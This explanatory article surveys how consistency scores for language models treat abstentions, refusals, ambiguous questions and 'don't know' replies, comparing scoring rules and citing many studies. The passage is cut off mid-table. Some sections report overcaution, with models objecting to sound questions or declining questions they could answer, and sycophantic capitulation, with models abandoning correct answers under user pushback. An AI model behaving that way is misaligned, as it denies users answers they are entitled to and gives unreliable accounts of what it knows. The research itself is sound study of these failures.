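# Abstention, ambiguity and underspecified questions in consistency scoring

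## What does a consistency score measure, and what does it take for granted?

A consistency test checks whether a language model's answers fit together. The tester asks the model several related questions, compares the answers, and reports how often they agree as a consistency score. Researchers want this score partly because it bears on how far anyone can rely on the model. If a slightly different wording would have produced a different answer, a reader has little reason to trust either one. The score also bears on whether the model holds anything like a stable belief.

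To measure consistency, a tester takes a proposition, a claim that is either true or false, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The tester asks about it in several ways, reduces each reply to an answer (yes, no, a name, a number), and compares the results. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure as one stage of a test for lying, because identifying a lie requires knowing what the model believes. The researchers ask a neutral question about the proposition three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model then records which answer, if any, each reply gives. "Some people say" counts as no clear answer. Reducing replies to answers also introduces errors. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

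Ren and colleagues label a model as having "no belief" if its answers conflict or its replies show a lack of knowledge. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the label does not distinguish self-contradiction from admissions of ignorance.

### The three commonest tests

The simplest test is to reword a question. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), which set the pattern for much later work, gives an example. If a model completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC, it has contradicted itself, because the two answers cannot both be true of the same question under the same reading.

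Another test pairs a statement with its negation, so the answers are consistent only if they differ. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey of logical reasoning by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the example of one version of Meta's Llama 2, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism.

The remaining test pairs a statement with something that follows from it. All iron is metal, so a model should not answer yes to "Is this material iron?" and no to "Is this material metal?". Answering no to the first question and yes to the second is consistent, since the material might be copper. Testers also build longer chains of inference. Cheng and colleagues cite a model that agreed that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but denied that a magpie has wings.

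### The formula

Suppose a tester rewords one question so that there are *n* versions, and collects *n* answers. These form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is:

consistency score = agreeing pairs ÷ all pairs

If five versions of the Seinfeld question get three replies of "NBC" and two of "ABC", the replies form ten pairs. The three NBC replies make three agreeing pairs and the two ABC replies make one, so the score is 4/10, or 0.4. This is lower than the share of replies that give the majority answer, which is 0.6. If four replies agree and one differs, the score is still only 0.6, because the differing reply disagrees with the other in four of the ten pairs.

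Other papers describe the same calculation differently. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, define the score as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt lead to the same choice. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the pair count to five runs of the same request and notes that this count is identical to the agreement term in Fleiss's framework, a statistical method for measuring agreement among several raters.

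For a negation test, a pair counts as "agreeing" when its answers are opposite. Implication needs a bigger adjustment. The usual measure, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, takes the cases where the model affirmed the first statement and calculates the share in which it then denied what follows. The consistency score is one minus that share. Cases where the model never affirmed the first statement are excluded.

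None of these calculations depends on whether the answers are correct. Elazar and colleagues show this with a dummy program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. It scores 100% for consistency but is right only 23.1% of the time. The best of the real models they tested, BERT-large, an early model, gave matching answers on 61.1% of pairs.

### Why agreement counts as evidence of belief

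A belief is about the world, so it should stay the same when the wording changes. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, treat some degree of logical consistency as one mark of a believer and use the rewording score as a measure of belief. They also test whether a model accepts what follows from other claims it accepts. For example, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain.

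*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) also gives a practical reason for testing consistency, which is that it needs no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it cannot be both, so a tester can catch a model that affirms both. Herrmann and Levinstein do not think coherence is enough, because too many other properties pass the same test. A model that tracked what most Westerners believe, for example, could look perfectly coherent. Their standard applies to representations inside a model, and they doubt that outward behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs.

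Experiments support a modest version of the idea. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added a sentence before each question that was on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer, then measured how much the answers shifted. Across 16 models, steadier answers were more often correct, though the strength of the link varied a lot. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, where chance is 50%, the stability score would rank the right one higher about 92% of the time on a set of arithmetic word problems and about 60% of the time on high-school statistics questions.

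Consistency also measures changes in individual answers that average accuracy can miss. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Ganesh and colleagues found that varying the prompt's structure changed the answers to more than half of the questions but barely moved overall accuracy, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

But a high consistency score is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. A model can also be consistently wrong. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after controlling for benchmark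 performance.

A low score is evidence that a model lacks a settled view only if its answers really disagree. When they do, a low score seems more informative than a high one.

### The two assumptions

The formula assumes that every question has one definite interpretation and that every reply commits the model to an answer.

The early tests were designed so that both assumptions held. Elazar and colleagues scored only relations with a single right answer. A television series has one original network, for example, whereas Greece borders several countries, so "Albania" and "Bulgaria" would not conflict as answers about its neighbours. They also restricted the model to a list of candidate answers, so it could not decline to answer. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) keeps both restrictions in its revised version of the same question set.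 Multiple-choice tests also ensure that there is always an answer to compare, since Ganesh and colleagues record whichever listed option the model assigns the highest probability. Xu and colleagues leave out some problematic questions, such as "Who is the current Prime Minister?".

A chatbot that replies freely to ordinary questions has no such restrictions, and the assumptions can then fail.

*More than one reading.* To "What is the capital of Georgia?" a model replies "Tbilisi." To "Which city is Georgia's capital?" it replies "Atlanta."

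The formula counts two different answers to a question about Georgia as a disagreement, even when both are right, one for the country and the other for the US state. A person could believe both without contradiction. A missing unit causes the same problem. If a question asks for the boiling point of water at sea level without specifying Celsius or Fahrenheit, "100 degrees" and "212 degrees" are both correct.

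*No commitment.* To "Did Mozart ever visit Prague?" a model replies "Yes." To "Was Mozart ever in Prague?" it replies "I don't know."

The second reply is not a "no", so it does not contradict the first about Mozart, but it does not exactly match it either. The formula does not cover this case, so the tester has to choose a rule. With four replies of "yes" and one of "I don't know", the score can be 1.0 or 0.6 depending on that rule.

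### The basic terms

The same words can commit a model to a claim in one reply but not in another. On a standard philosophical account, which Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Assertion and Belief*, to assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. A pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet does neither. The researchers tested whether 12 models make this distinction, using sentences of the form "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models accepted these sentences more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud than when the speaker was asserting it, by an average of 40 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and 53 with it. A consistency score should therefore not count a reply that merely quotes a claim as an answer.

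The following terms keep the different cases apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | What a reply asserts about the proposition asked, which may be nothing | "Yes, he visited Prague" commits the model to the visit |
| Non-answer | Any reply that gives no definite answer, whatever the reason | "That is an interesting question" |
| Abstention | A non-answer given because the model does not know or is not sure | "I don't know whether he did" |
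| Refusal | A non-answer given because the model will not answer, whether or not it could | "I can't discuss that" |
| Hedge | Wording that weakens a commitment without withdrawing it | "He probably did" |
| Ambiguous question | A question whose wording has two or more readings with different right answers | "What is the capital of Georgia?" |
| Underspecified question | A question that omits a detail, such as a date, place or unit, on which the right answer depends | "Who is the prime minister?" |
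| Coverage | The share of questions, or of question pairs, that receive definite answers | Four definite answers to five questions: 80% |

Hedges and abstentions both express doubt, but Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, offer a usable test for telling them apart. A model suspends judgement when it explicitly withholds endorsement from both a claim and its negation. If it disclaims certainty but still affirms the claim, it remains committed to it, though more weakly. They define endorsement by the output alone, as presenting a proposition as true, so the test can be applied without first settling whether a model can mean what it says.

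Coverage depends on whether the unit is the question or the pair. In the table's example, the model answers four of the five questions, so coverage of questions is 80%. Only six of the ten pairs contain two definite answers, so coverage of pairs is 60%. A report that gives "coverage" without naming the unit is hard to interpret.

Other authors use some of these words differently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including one on safety grounds. Ganesh and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the share of questions on which a model's choice changes with the prompt. They report an ambiguity of 52% for one model on Med-HALT, which means that its choice changed on 52% of the questions, though the questions may be clear.

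### A field without a standard definition

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of "consistency" either. Some authors devise a definition to suit their own work, some use a very broad one, and others give none. The definitions cover quite different aspects of behaviour and sometimes contradict each other. The survey sorts them into a logical group, which includes the three tests above, and an informal group, which includes holding to the same moral values across situations.

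The measurements vary as much as the definitions. Most studies compare outputs in pairs and average the results, according to Novikova and colleagues, but the comparisons range from matching words to checking whether one text contradicts another. A second survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), lists one metric that compares predictions across different prompts and random seeds, another that uses paraphrases of a single prompt, and a third that uses another language model as judge. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a model's belief in a claim by supposing, one at a time, each statement the model does not disbelieve, and calculating the share of these under which the belief still holds. Two papers can therefore easily report "consistency" figures that have no common scale.

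In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a user study (n = 2,976) and found that current methods of measuring consistency typically match people's perceptions of it poorly. They recommend that evaluators use human judgements more widely.

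## What can a non-answer mean, and how is it recognised?

A model that replies "I can't answer that" may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and be following a rule against sharing it. A consistency test that records both cases as "no answer" loses this distinction and most of what the reply could show about the model's beliefs.

### Seven kinds of non-answer

| Kind | Question | Sample reply | What it shows about belief |
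|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "Who won the Norwegian football cup in 1934?" | "I don't know." | If sincere, the model has no view |
| Suspended judgement | "Was Homer a single poet?" | "The evidence points both ways, so I take no side." | The model treats the evidence as balanced and affirms neither answer |
| Refusal on policy | "What is this actor's home address?" | "I can't share private addresses." | Nothing about the address, which the model may or may not know |
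| Premise rejection | "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" | "He won only one." | A definite belief that the question assumes something false |
| Request for clarification | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | "Do you mean the country or the US state?" | The model treats the question as ambiguous, and may know both answers |
| Report that the information settles nothing | "Ann is older than Bea, and Cal is older than Bea. Is Ann older than Cal?" | "Those facts don't settle it." | A definite belief about what follows from the facts given |
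| Technical failure | "Did Mozart ever visit Prague?" | "Mozart's travels in Bohemia began when he" | Nothing |

Only ignorance and suspended judgement are abstentions in the sense defined earlier. Premise rejections and reports of insufficient information are claims that a tester can check. If a model replies "He won only one" to the Einstein question and "1935" to a rewording of it, it has contradicted itself, because "1935" can be right only if he won a second prize. A report of insufficient information can also be wrong. If the puzzle had said that Bea was older than Cal, Ann would have been older than Cal too, and the same reply would have been a mistake. For this reason, some logic tests include "unknown" as a formal answer label.

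Even a plain "I don't know" does not always mean that a model lacks the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true/false questions sharply raised abstention in every model tested. Without that option, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had declined.

The wording of a reply often fails to identify its kind. "I can't answer that" would fit ignorance, policy or missing information equally well. Wen and colleagues adopt a list of five types of abstention wording, in which a model:

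- says it cannot assist
- disputes the query
- gives several perspectives without preferring one
- answers cautiously with a disclaimer about risk
- declines for lack of knowledge or certainty

The list only partly matches the table. A cautious answer with a disclaimer is still an answer, and the list omits clarifying questions and replies that break off. Wen and colleagues class replies that ignore or reframe the question as failures to follow instructions.

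There is some evidence that the kinds of non-answer also differ inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found three "directions", which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to make it abstain more or less. Each corresponds to a different cause of abstention: a problem with the query, a limit of the model's knowledge, or a conflict with human values. The directions overlapped only partly. The experiments covered two small models, so they only modestly support the idea that "I don't know" and "I won't say" have different origins.

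### Having no view and deciding to hold none

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgement is, or at least involves, an attitude in its own right, and is more than lacking a belief. Someone who has never wondered whether Homer was a single poet has no belief either way, but hasn't suspended judgement. Having thought about the question isn't enough either, since a person can consider it briefly and then drop it without taking any stance.

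*Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) goes further, claiming that a person suspends judgement on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. This claim is easier to doubt, because it seems possible to be neutral on whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars while being sure that nobody will find out and having no plans to try.

Even the weaker claim matters for consistency. Suppose a model with no view about Homer says "I don't know" to one wording and "yes" to the next. The "yes" may be a guess, and it conflicts with no earlier stance. If the model had instead said that the evidence was balanced and that it took no side, a "yes" a moment later, with no new evidence, would mean that its stance had changed. Those two replies are in tension, even though they don't contradict each other about Homer.

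Suspended judgement and ignorance are hard to tell apart from text alone. Sokol and colleagues' test for suspended judgement identifies replies that take no side, but an ignorant model can also pass it. Giving reasons on both sides is better evidence of suspension, especially if the model gives similar reasons when the question is reworded. Even then, the model could have learned even-handed phrasing for controversial topics without weighing the reasons.

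A measure of confidence doesn't settle the matter either. Friedman's *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013) argues against identifying suspension with any particular degree of confidence. Roughly, the argument is that a person could be neutral about ten unrelated claims and give each a probability of one half. The probability that all ten are true would then be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, but the person may still be neutral about whether they are all true.

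### What confidence can and cannot detect

A language model's low confidence has a similar limitation. It can mean that the model is likely to get an answerable question wrong, or that the question has no right answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether confidence distinguishes these cases. It sorted questions into answerable ones that the model got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. It measured confidence in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using the probabilities that each model assigned to the words it produced.

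Confidence tracked correctness fairly well. A simple classifier using the confidence figures ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. The same kind of classifier scored only 54% to 67% at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The models were about as confident when answering an unanswerable question as when getting an ordinary one wrong.

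A classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 97% to 99% at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but much of that success came from the choice of questions. The two kinds of question in the benchmark differed in vocabulary and subject, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 87%.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on false assumptions. Confidence was almost useless for spotting those questions (50% to 58%), while the classifiers trained on the models' internal activity reached 69% to 73%. The models answered questions with false assumptions as fluently as they answered the others.

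Telling models to look for false premises made them object more often, but didn't make them much better at choosing when to object. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly disputed none of the false premises in a sample of 120 questions. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption, the model disputed 74% of the false premises but also objected to 57% of 120 sound questions. One reply denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, disputing 76% of the false premises and objecting to 78% of the sound questions.

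This weakens the case for treating every premise rejection as evidence of settled belief. A rejection commits the model to a claim, and a tester can reasonably look for contradictions with it. But if the prompt invited objections, the model may have raised one to comply, and might have accepted the same premise under another prompt. Wagner tested only small models and does not claim that the pattern holds for much larger ones.

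### How merging the kinds distorts results

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how language models respond when a user objects to a correct answer. They tested eight models with up to 14 billion parameters on 568 trivia questions. After the model answered, the user pushed back in one of four ways, each with five wordings: simply doubting the answer, citing an authority, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think. A second language model then judged whether the new reply committed to the correct answer, committed to a wrong one, withdrew the answer without giving another, or was unclear.

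A reply that commits to no answer can dispute the user's premise without defending or withdrawing the original answer, even though it looks like a belief abandoned under pressure. Aamir and Bin Adil found such cases when they read some of these replies. For example, when the user said that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends.

The researchers added a second round of judging to separate these premise rejections, which comment on the user's message, from genuine withdrawals of belief. Premise rejections made up 50.0% of the raw "abandonment" verdicts for Llama-3B, 98.6% for Qwen-0.5B, and between those figures for the other models.

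The wording of the pushback explains much of this. One version of each type came from the researchers' earlier work, and those versions produced apparent abandonment in 0.9% of cases. Three of the new wordings produced it in 25% to 30%. These three had dropped an explicit request to reconsider, so the models responded to the remark itself. A tester who compared only the raw rates could easily have concluded that some wordings were far better at making models abandon their beliefs.

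After the correction, genuine abandonment was still roughly ten times as common in the Llama models as in Qwen models of similar size, as the raw figures had suggested.

Merging non-answers with wrong answers caused a separate problem, removing a clear result for Qwen-1.5B. Aamir and Bin Adil compared emotional pushback with simple doubt on the same questions. On 15 questions only the emotional version led to a wrong answer, and on 37 only the simple version did, a ratio of 0.41, so simple doubt seemed more disruptive. When they also counted abandoned answers as disruption, the ratio became 1.47 and emotional pushback seemed more disruptive, though this second figure could be chance (p = 0.079). The direction did not change in Qwen-7B or Llama-8B.

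These results depend on the judge, which agreed with a human on 81% of 200 sampled replies. It recognised withdrawals well, and the human agreed with 26 of its 29 verdicts. Its "unclear" label was much less reliable, since seven of the 12 replies it marked unclear contained a plainly correct answer. The human was one of the researchers, so the check is evidence that the judge applied their rules fairly well, but weaker evidence that the rules were right.

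### How testers recognise a non-answer

The simplest method is a phrase list. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used one that counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains an expression such as "I don't know", "not sure", "cannot answer" or "unknown". The method is transparent and gives the same result every time, but it makes mistakes that no human would. If a model were asked who lies beneath the Arc de Triomphe and correctly replied "The Unknown Soldier", the list would count the reply as an abstention. It also misses non-answers that contain none of its phrases, such as a paragraph about a football cup that doesn't name the winner when the question asked who won.

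A model judge can handle such cases because it reads the whole reply, but its results depend on the definition it applies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 20 datasets and defines abstention as a response that "refrains from directly answering the question". The definition covers admissions of ignorance, expressions of uncertainty, caveats, objections to the prompt and partial answers. Under this definition, a reply that states an assumption before answering, such as "Assuming you mean the country, Tbilisi", could also count. The judge, a small Llama model, outputs only "yes" or "no" for each reply. It was 88% accurate on a sample that humans had labelled.

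A broad definition suits the purpose of the benchmark, which is to find out whether models hold back when they should. Its questions come from six scenarios:

- the answer is unknown
- the question has a false premise
- the model's information may be out of date
- the answer is subjective
- the context lacks a key detail
- the user's intent is unclear

But these labels describe the question, not the reply. A model that says "I don't know" to a question with a false premise can get credit for abstaining even if it hasn't noticed that the premise is false. To compare replies for consistency, a tester needs to know whether the model noticed.

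In Moon's study, the phrase list and a model judge gave very different results for RL-Zero General, a reasoning model in the open OLMo 3 family. The model was given 200 questions and told to abstain if it had less than a 75% chance of being right. The judge classed 20% of the replies as abstentions, and the phrase list classed 1%. Moon did not resolve the difference. One possible reason is that this model never marks where its reasoning ends, so the graders received the entire transcript, and a decision not to answer is unlikely to appear in the first sentence of a long piece of reasoning.

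Moon's main experiment covered 12 versions of four small open models. On a random sample of 240 replies, the judge's grades matched the human-adjudicated labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a simple grader that combined the phrase list with a search for the correct answer. The phrase list almost never detected an abstention in three of the four model families, because those models rarely stated one in their first sentence.

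*Declared decisions.* Testers can avoid most of the interpretation by asking the model to declare its decision. Moon did this by adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The judge and the phrase list then disagreed about abstention on just 0.4% of replies on average, compared with about 9% without the line. But the line also changed what the models did. Under the same 75% rule, it raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A tester gets a clear record this way, though of behaviour that the extra line has altered. (Whether models obey such thresholds is a separate matter.)

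*Unfinished replies.* A judge can also mistake a truncated reply for a cautious one. Moon tested an intermediate version of SmolLM3 under the same 75% rule, and 99% of its replies hit the length limit. The judge graded many of these fragments as abstentions, so the model scored better than the finished versions that followed it. Moon attributes the good score to the truncation. Moon also tested OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, on 100 questions. With no instruction about abstaining, its recorded abstention rate was 21%, but 18 of those 21 percentage points came from replies that ran out of space before the reasoning ended, which Moon's coding rule automatically counted as abstentions.

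With reasoning models, coders must also decide whether to code the reasoning or the final reply. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. Models often note the gap in their reasoning, then assume a figure and give an exact price. When Qwen3-4B explicitly noted a missing premise, it still went on to answer more than 40% of the time.

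In such a case, the model concludes in its reasoning that the information does not determine the answer, but still commits to a price in its final reply. Kirichenko and colleagues normally judge only the final reply. When they also gave the judge the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but a smaller share of the abstentions it recorded were appropriate. For a consistency score, it is better to code the final reply because it contains the answer the model commits to. The reasoning is still worth keeping because it can show that the model based the price on an invented figure.

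*Full and partial abstention.* A single label also fails when one reply both abstains and answers. Wen and colleagues call this partial abstention, as when a model says that it can't answer and then suggests what the answer might be. A full abstention offers no answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had their judge record separately whether a reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer, because a single label would undercount the many replies that rejected a question's premise and still gave a concrete value.

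The two records allow four combinations:

| | Attempts an answer | Attempts no answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstains** | Partial abstention: "I can't be sure, but perhaps 1787" | Full abstention: "I don't know" |
| **Does not abstain** | Ordinary answer: "1787" | Neither: "Which visit do you mean?" |

A reply that breaks off mid-sentence can also fall into the "neither" cell, along with clarifying questions. The tester can separate the two by recording whether the model finished its reply or hit the length limit.

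## How should "don't know" count beside a definite answer?

After sorting the replies into answers and non-answers, a tester must decide how to score pairs that contain one of each, such as "yes" and "I don't know". Researchers have done this in several ways, and the choice can change a score by 40 percentage points.

Suppose a tester asks ten yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, and gets ten pairs of replies:

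- five pairs agree
- one pair contradicts
- three pairs join a definite answer to "don't know"
- one pair is "don't know" twice

| Rule | What the tester does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Leaves out every pair that contains a non-answer | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
| Own-label | Treats "don't know" as one more answer, which agrees only with itself | (5 + 1) ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Compatibility | Counts only outright contradictions as failures | (5 + 3 + 1) ÷ 10 | 90% |
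| Failure | Counts every pair that contains a non-answer as inconsistent | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| Half credit | Follows the own-label rule, but gives each mixed pair half a point | (5 + 1 + 1.5) ÷ 10 | 75% |

The rule can also decide which of two models scores higher. A second model that never answers "don't know", and gives consistent answers to eight of the ten questions and contradictory answers to two, would score 80% under every rule. It would rank below the first model under the drop and compatibility rules, and above it under the other three.

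The failure rule always gives the lowest score and the compatibility rule the highest, though other rules can tie with them. The half-credit score is always midway between the own-label and compatibility scores. The drop rule is less predictable. If one pair of answers agreed, one contradicted and eight were "don't know" both times, the drop score would be 50% and the own-label score 90%.

A single "don't know" affects the score more when the tester compares many wordings of one question. If four replies are "yes" and one is "don't know", the score is 100% under the drop and compatibility rules, 80% under half credit, and 60% under the other two rules.

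### The case for and against each rule

The drop rule stays closest to the score's original purpose, which is to measure how often definite answers are consistent with each other, and it doesn't penalise a model for answering "don't know". Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, used a version of it on 26 models. They sorted replies to factual questions into correct, wrong and uninformative, and calculated consistency only for the correct and wrong ones. They reported the uninformative share separately because an uninformative reply was the best possible result for some questions. Half of their 6,000 questions concerned future events or invented people, which no model could have known about.

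Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model would keep its answer by asking the question again in 20 multiple-choice versions. Each listed the model's original answer, three alternatives and "unsure". Choosing "unsure" counted as a mismatch, as did choosing a different answer. The study dropped an initial "don't know" but penalised a later one, so the label "drop rule" describes only how it handled the first response.

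The drop rule cannot detect when a model gives a definite answer to one wording of a question and says "don't know" to another. It can also leave very few pairs, and since each model abstains on different questions, two models' scores may be based on different sets of pairs. If no pair has two definite answers, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) deals with the same problem in majority voting, where a tester samples several answers to a question and takes the most common. The paper counts invalid outputs as abstentions and gives a score of zero to a set with only invalid outputs. It also reports accuracy when all invalid outputs are treated as one incorrect answer. If two samples give the right answer and three are invalid, the right answer wins under the first method but loses 3–2 under the second.

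Under the own-label rule, the score measures whether a model responds in the same way each time. This is useful because someone who gets a date on Monday and "I don't know" on Tuesday has reason to question both replies. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025), a study of what models say about North Korea, applies a strict version of this rule. The researchers repeat each prompt and count how many types of answer appear: true, false, uncertain or a refusal. Fewer types mean higher consistency, however often each occurs, so four "uncertain" replies and one refusal score the same as three of one and two of the other. The researchers chose this method because they believe even one refusal can strongly affect how a user sees the model.

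Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, apply the idea to probabilities. They asked models about more than 300 topics, including euthanasia, and measured how far the probabilities of "supports" and "opposes" shifted between related questions. Some tests added an option to abstain. Under their measure, which is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between probability distributions), a complete switch from "supports" to abstaining counts as much as a complete switch to "opposes". The maximum is about 0.46 with two options and 0.56 with three, so raw results with and without the abstain option are not directly comparable. Most models were slightly more consistent when they could abstain.

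One objection to the own-label rule is that it penalizes becoming unsure as much as reversing an answer, which is a larger change. The tester must also decide whether "I don't know" and "I can't discuss that" share a label.

Researchers can adopt this rule by accident. In *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023), a model compares pairs of its own answers and labels each pair "Same" if they describe exactly the same thing and "Contradicted" otherwise. Taken literally, this instruction counts "NBC" and "I don't know" as a contradiction, and two replies of "I don't know" as a match. The method is meant to find questions that a model cannot answer, but a model that replied "I don't know" every time could get a perfect consistency score.

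Counting "don't know" as a failure makes sense when a model ought to know the answer and the user needs it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) count abstentions on real-world facts as incorrect in *Composition Collapse*. They study whether models can combine facts they already know, so they first need to establish that a model can reliably produce each fact.

This rule seems the hardest to defend as a general measure of consistency. It gives two "don't know" answers the same mark as a "yes" and a "no", so a low score is no longer evidence of conflict. It also rewards guessing. If the model in the ten-pair example replaced its pair of "don't know" answers with two matching guesses, its score would rise from 50% to 60% even though it had learned nothing.

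Giving half credit to a pair with one "don't know" and one definite answer treats it as a partial disagreement. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach in *Think Again!*, where they asked ten models opinion questions, five times each. They placed the answers on a line from −1 to 1, with the opposite extremes at the ends and "neutral" at 0. They put refusals half a unit to one side of the line, because "neutral" is itself an answer. A pair of replies loses credit in proportion to the distance between them, and the two extremes, which are two units apart, get none.

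The Pythagorean theorem puts a refusal √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, units from either extreme. A refusal paired with an extreme answer therefore scores 1 − 1.12/2, or about 0.44. A refusal paired with a moderate answer scores about 0.65, and one paired with "neutral" scores 0.75. Kour and colleagues leave out invalid replies, but they count refusals as neutral in a separate measure of how opinionated the models are.

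Nothing in the replies shows that a mixed pair should earn exactly half credit. In the ten-pair example, the three mixed pairs together lower the score by 1.5 points, more than the single contradiction, which lowers it by one. A tester who gave each mixed pair 0.8 of a point would reverse that order, but would have no better evidence for choosing 0.8.

The compatibility rule follows most directly from what "don't know" means, since a reply that asserts nothing cannot contradict anything. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, base a test on this principle. But the rule makes "don't know" the safest reply, and in the ten-pair example it counts all three mixed pairs as successes, even though whether the model answered depended on the wording.

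### "Unknown" as a third value

"Yes", "no" and "don't know" resemble the values of a three-valued logic, which adds a third value to true and false. The logician Stephen Kleene described his third value as "an absence of information". *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) cites that description when assigning that third value to answers that a grader marked "not attempted".

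In such a logic, the negation of a true claim is false, and vice versa. If the available information does not settle a claim, it does not settle the negation either, so the negation of an "unknown" claim is also "unknown".

In a negation test, the tester adjusts the own-label rule so that opposite definite answers count as agreeing. A model that affirms a sentence but replies "unknown" to its negation then fails the test, even though it has not contradicted itself. Replying "unknown" to both sentences passes.

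"Or" is more awkward. In Kleene's best-known system, joining two unknown claims with "or" produces another unknown claim. But someone who doesn't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and doesn't know whether it is odd, still knows that it is one or the other. "Unknown" describes a state of information, and the truth of a compound claim can be clear when the truth of its parts is not. Logic benchmarks usually avoid this problem by defining their labels in terms of what follows from a set of premises:

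- *true* if the premises entail the claim
- *false* if they entail its negation
- *unknown* if they entail neither

A single third label can still cover different situations. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) examines the "neutral" label that people use when judging whether one sentence follows from another or conflicts with it. An annotator might choose "neutral" after finding no strong reason for either verdict, or after finding strong reasons for both.

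Allen and colleagues separate these situations by asking a model whether it can verify each claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. Answering "no" to both indicates a gap in the model's knowledge, while answering "yes" to both reveals a conflict that a single question could miss. In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. On two sets of factual questions, asking both questions improved a standard accuracy measure by about six percentage points over asking one. The method also abstained more, so the improvement applies to a smaller set of answers.

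Contradictory premises need separate treatment because, in classical logic, they entail every claim. A claim and its negation then both follow, so the negation map fails. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) counts "Indeterminate" as the correct response when premises conflict, but its prompt does not tell models to use the label that way. The paper acknowledges that a reply may therefore depend on how a model interpreted the labels as well as on whether it noticed the contradiction.

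### Genuine and epistemic "unknown"

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of "unknown". The answer is *genuine* if the premises leave the claim open, and *epistemic* if the premises settle the claim but the model says "unknown" anyway, perhaps because it is uncertain, unstable or cautious.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to label 204 items from FOLIO, a set of short logic puzzles, without writing out their reasoning. The models saw the premises and conclusions as logical formulas, which removed any doubt about what adding "not" meant. The results imply that the premises settled 135 of the conclusions and left 69 open.

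| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Said "unknown" where the premises settled the matter | 41.5% | 72.6% |
| Said "unknown" where the premises left it open | 88.4% | 81.2% |

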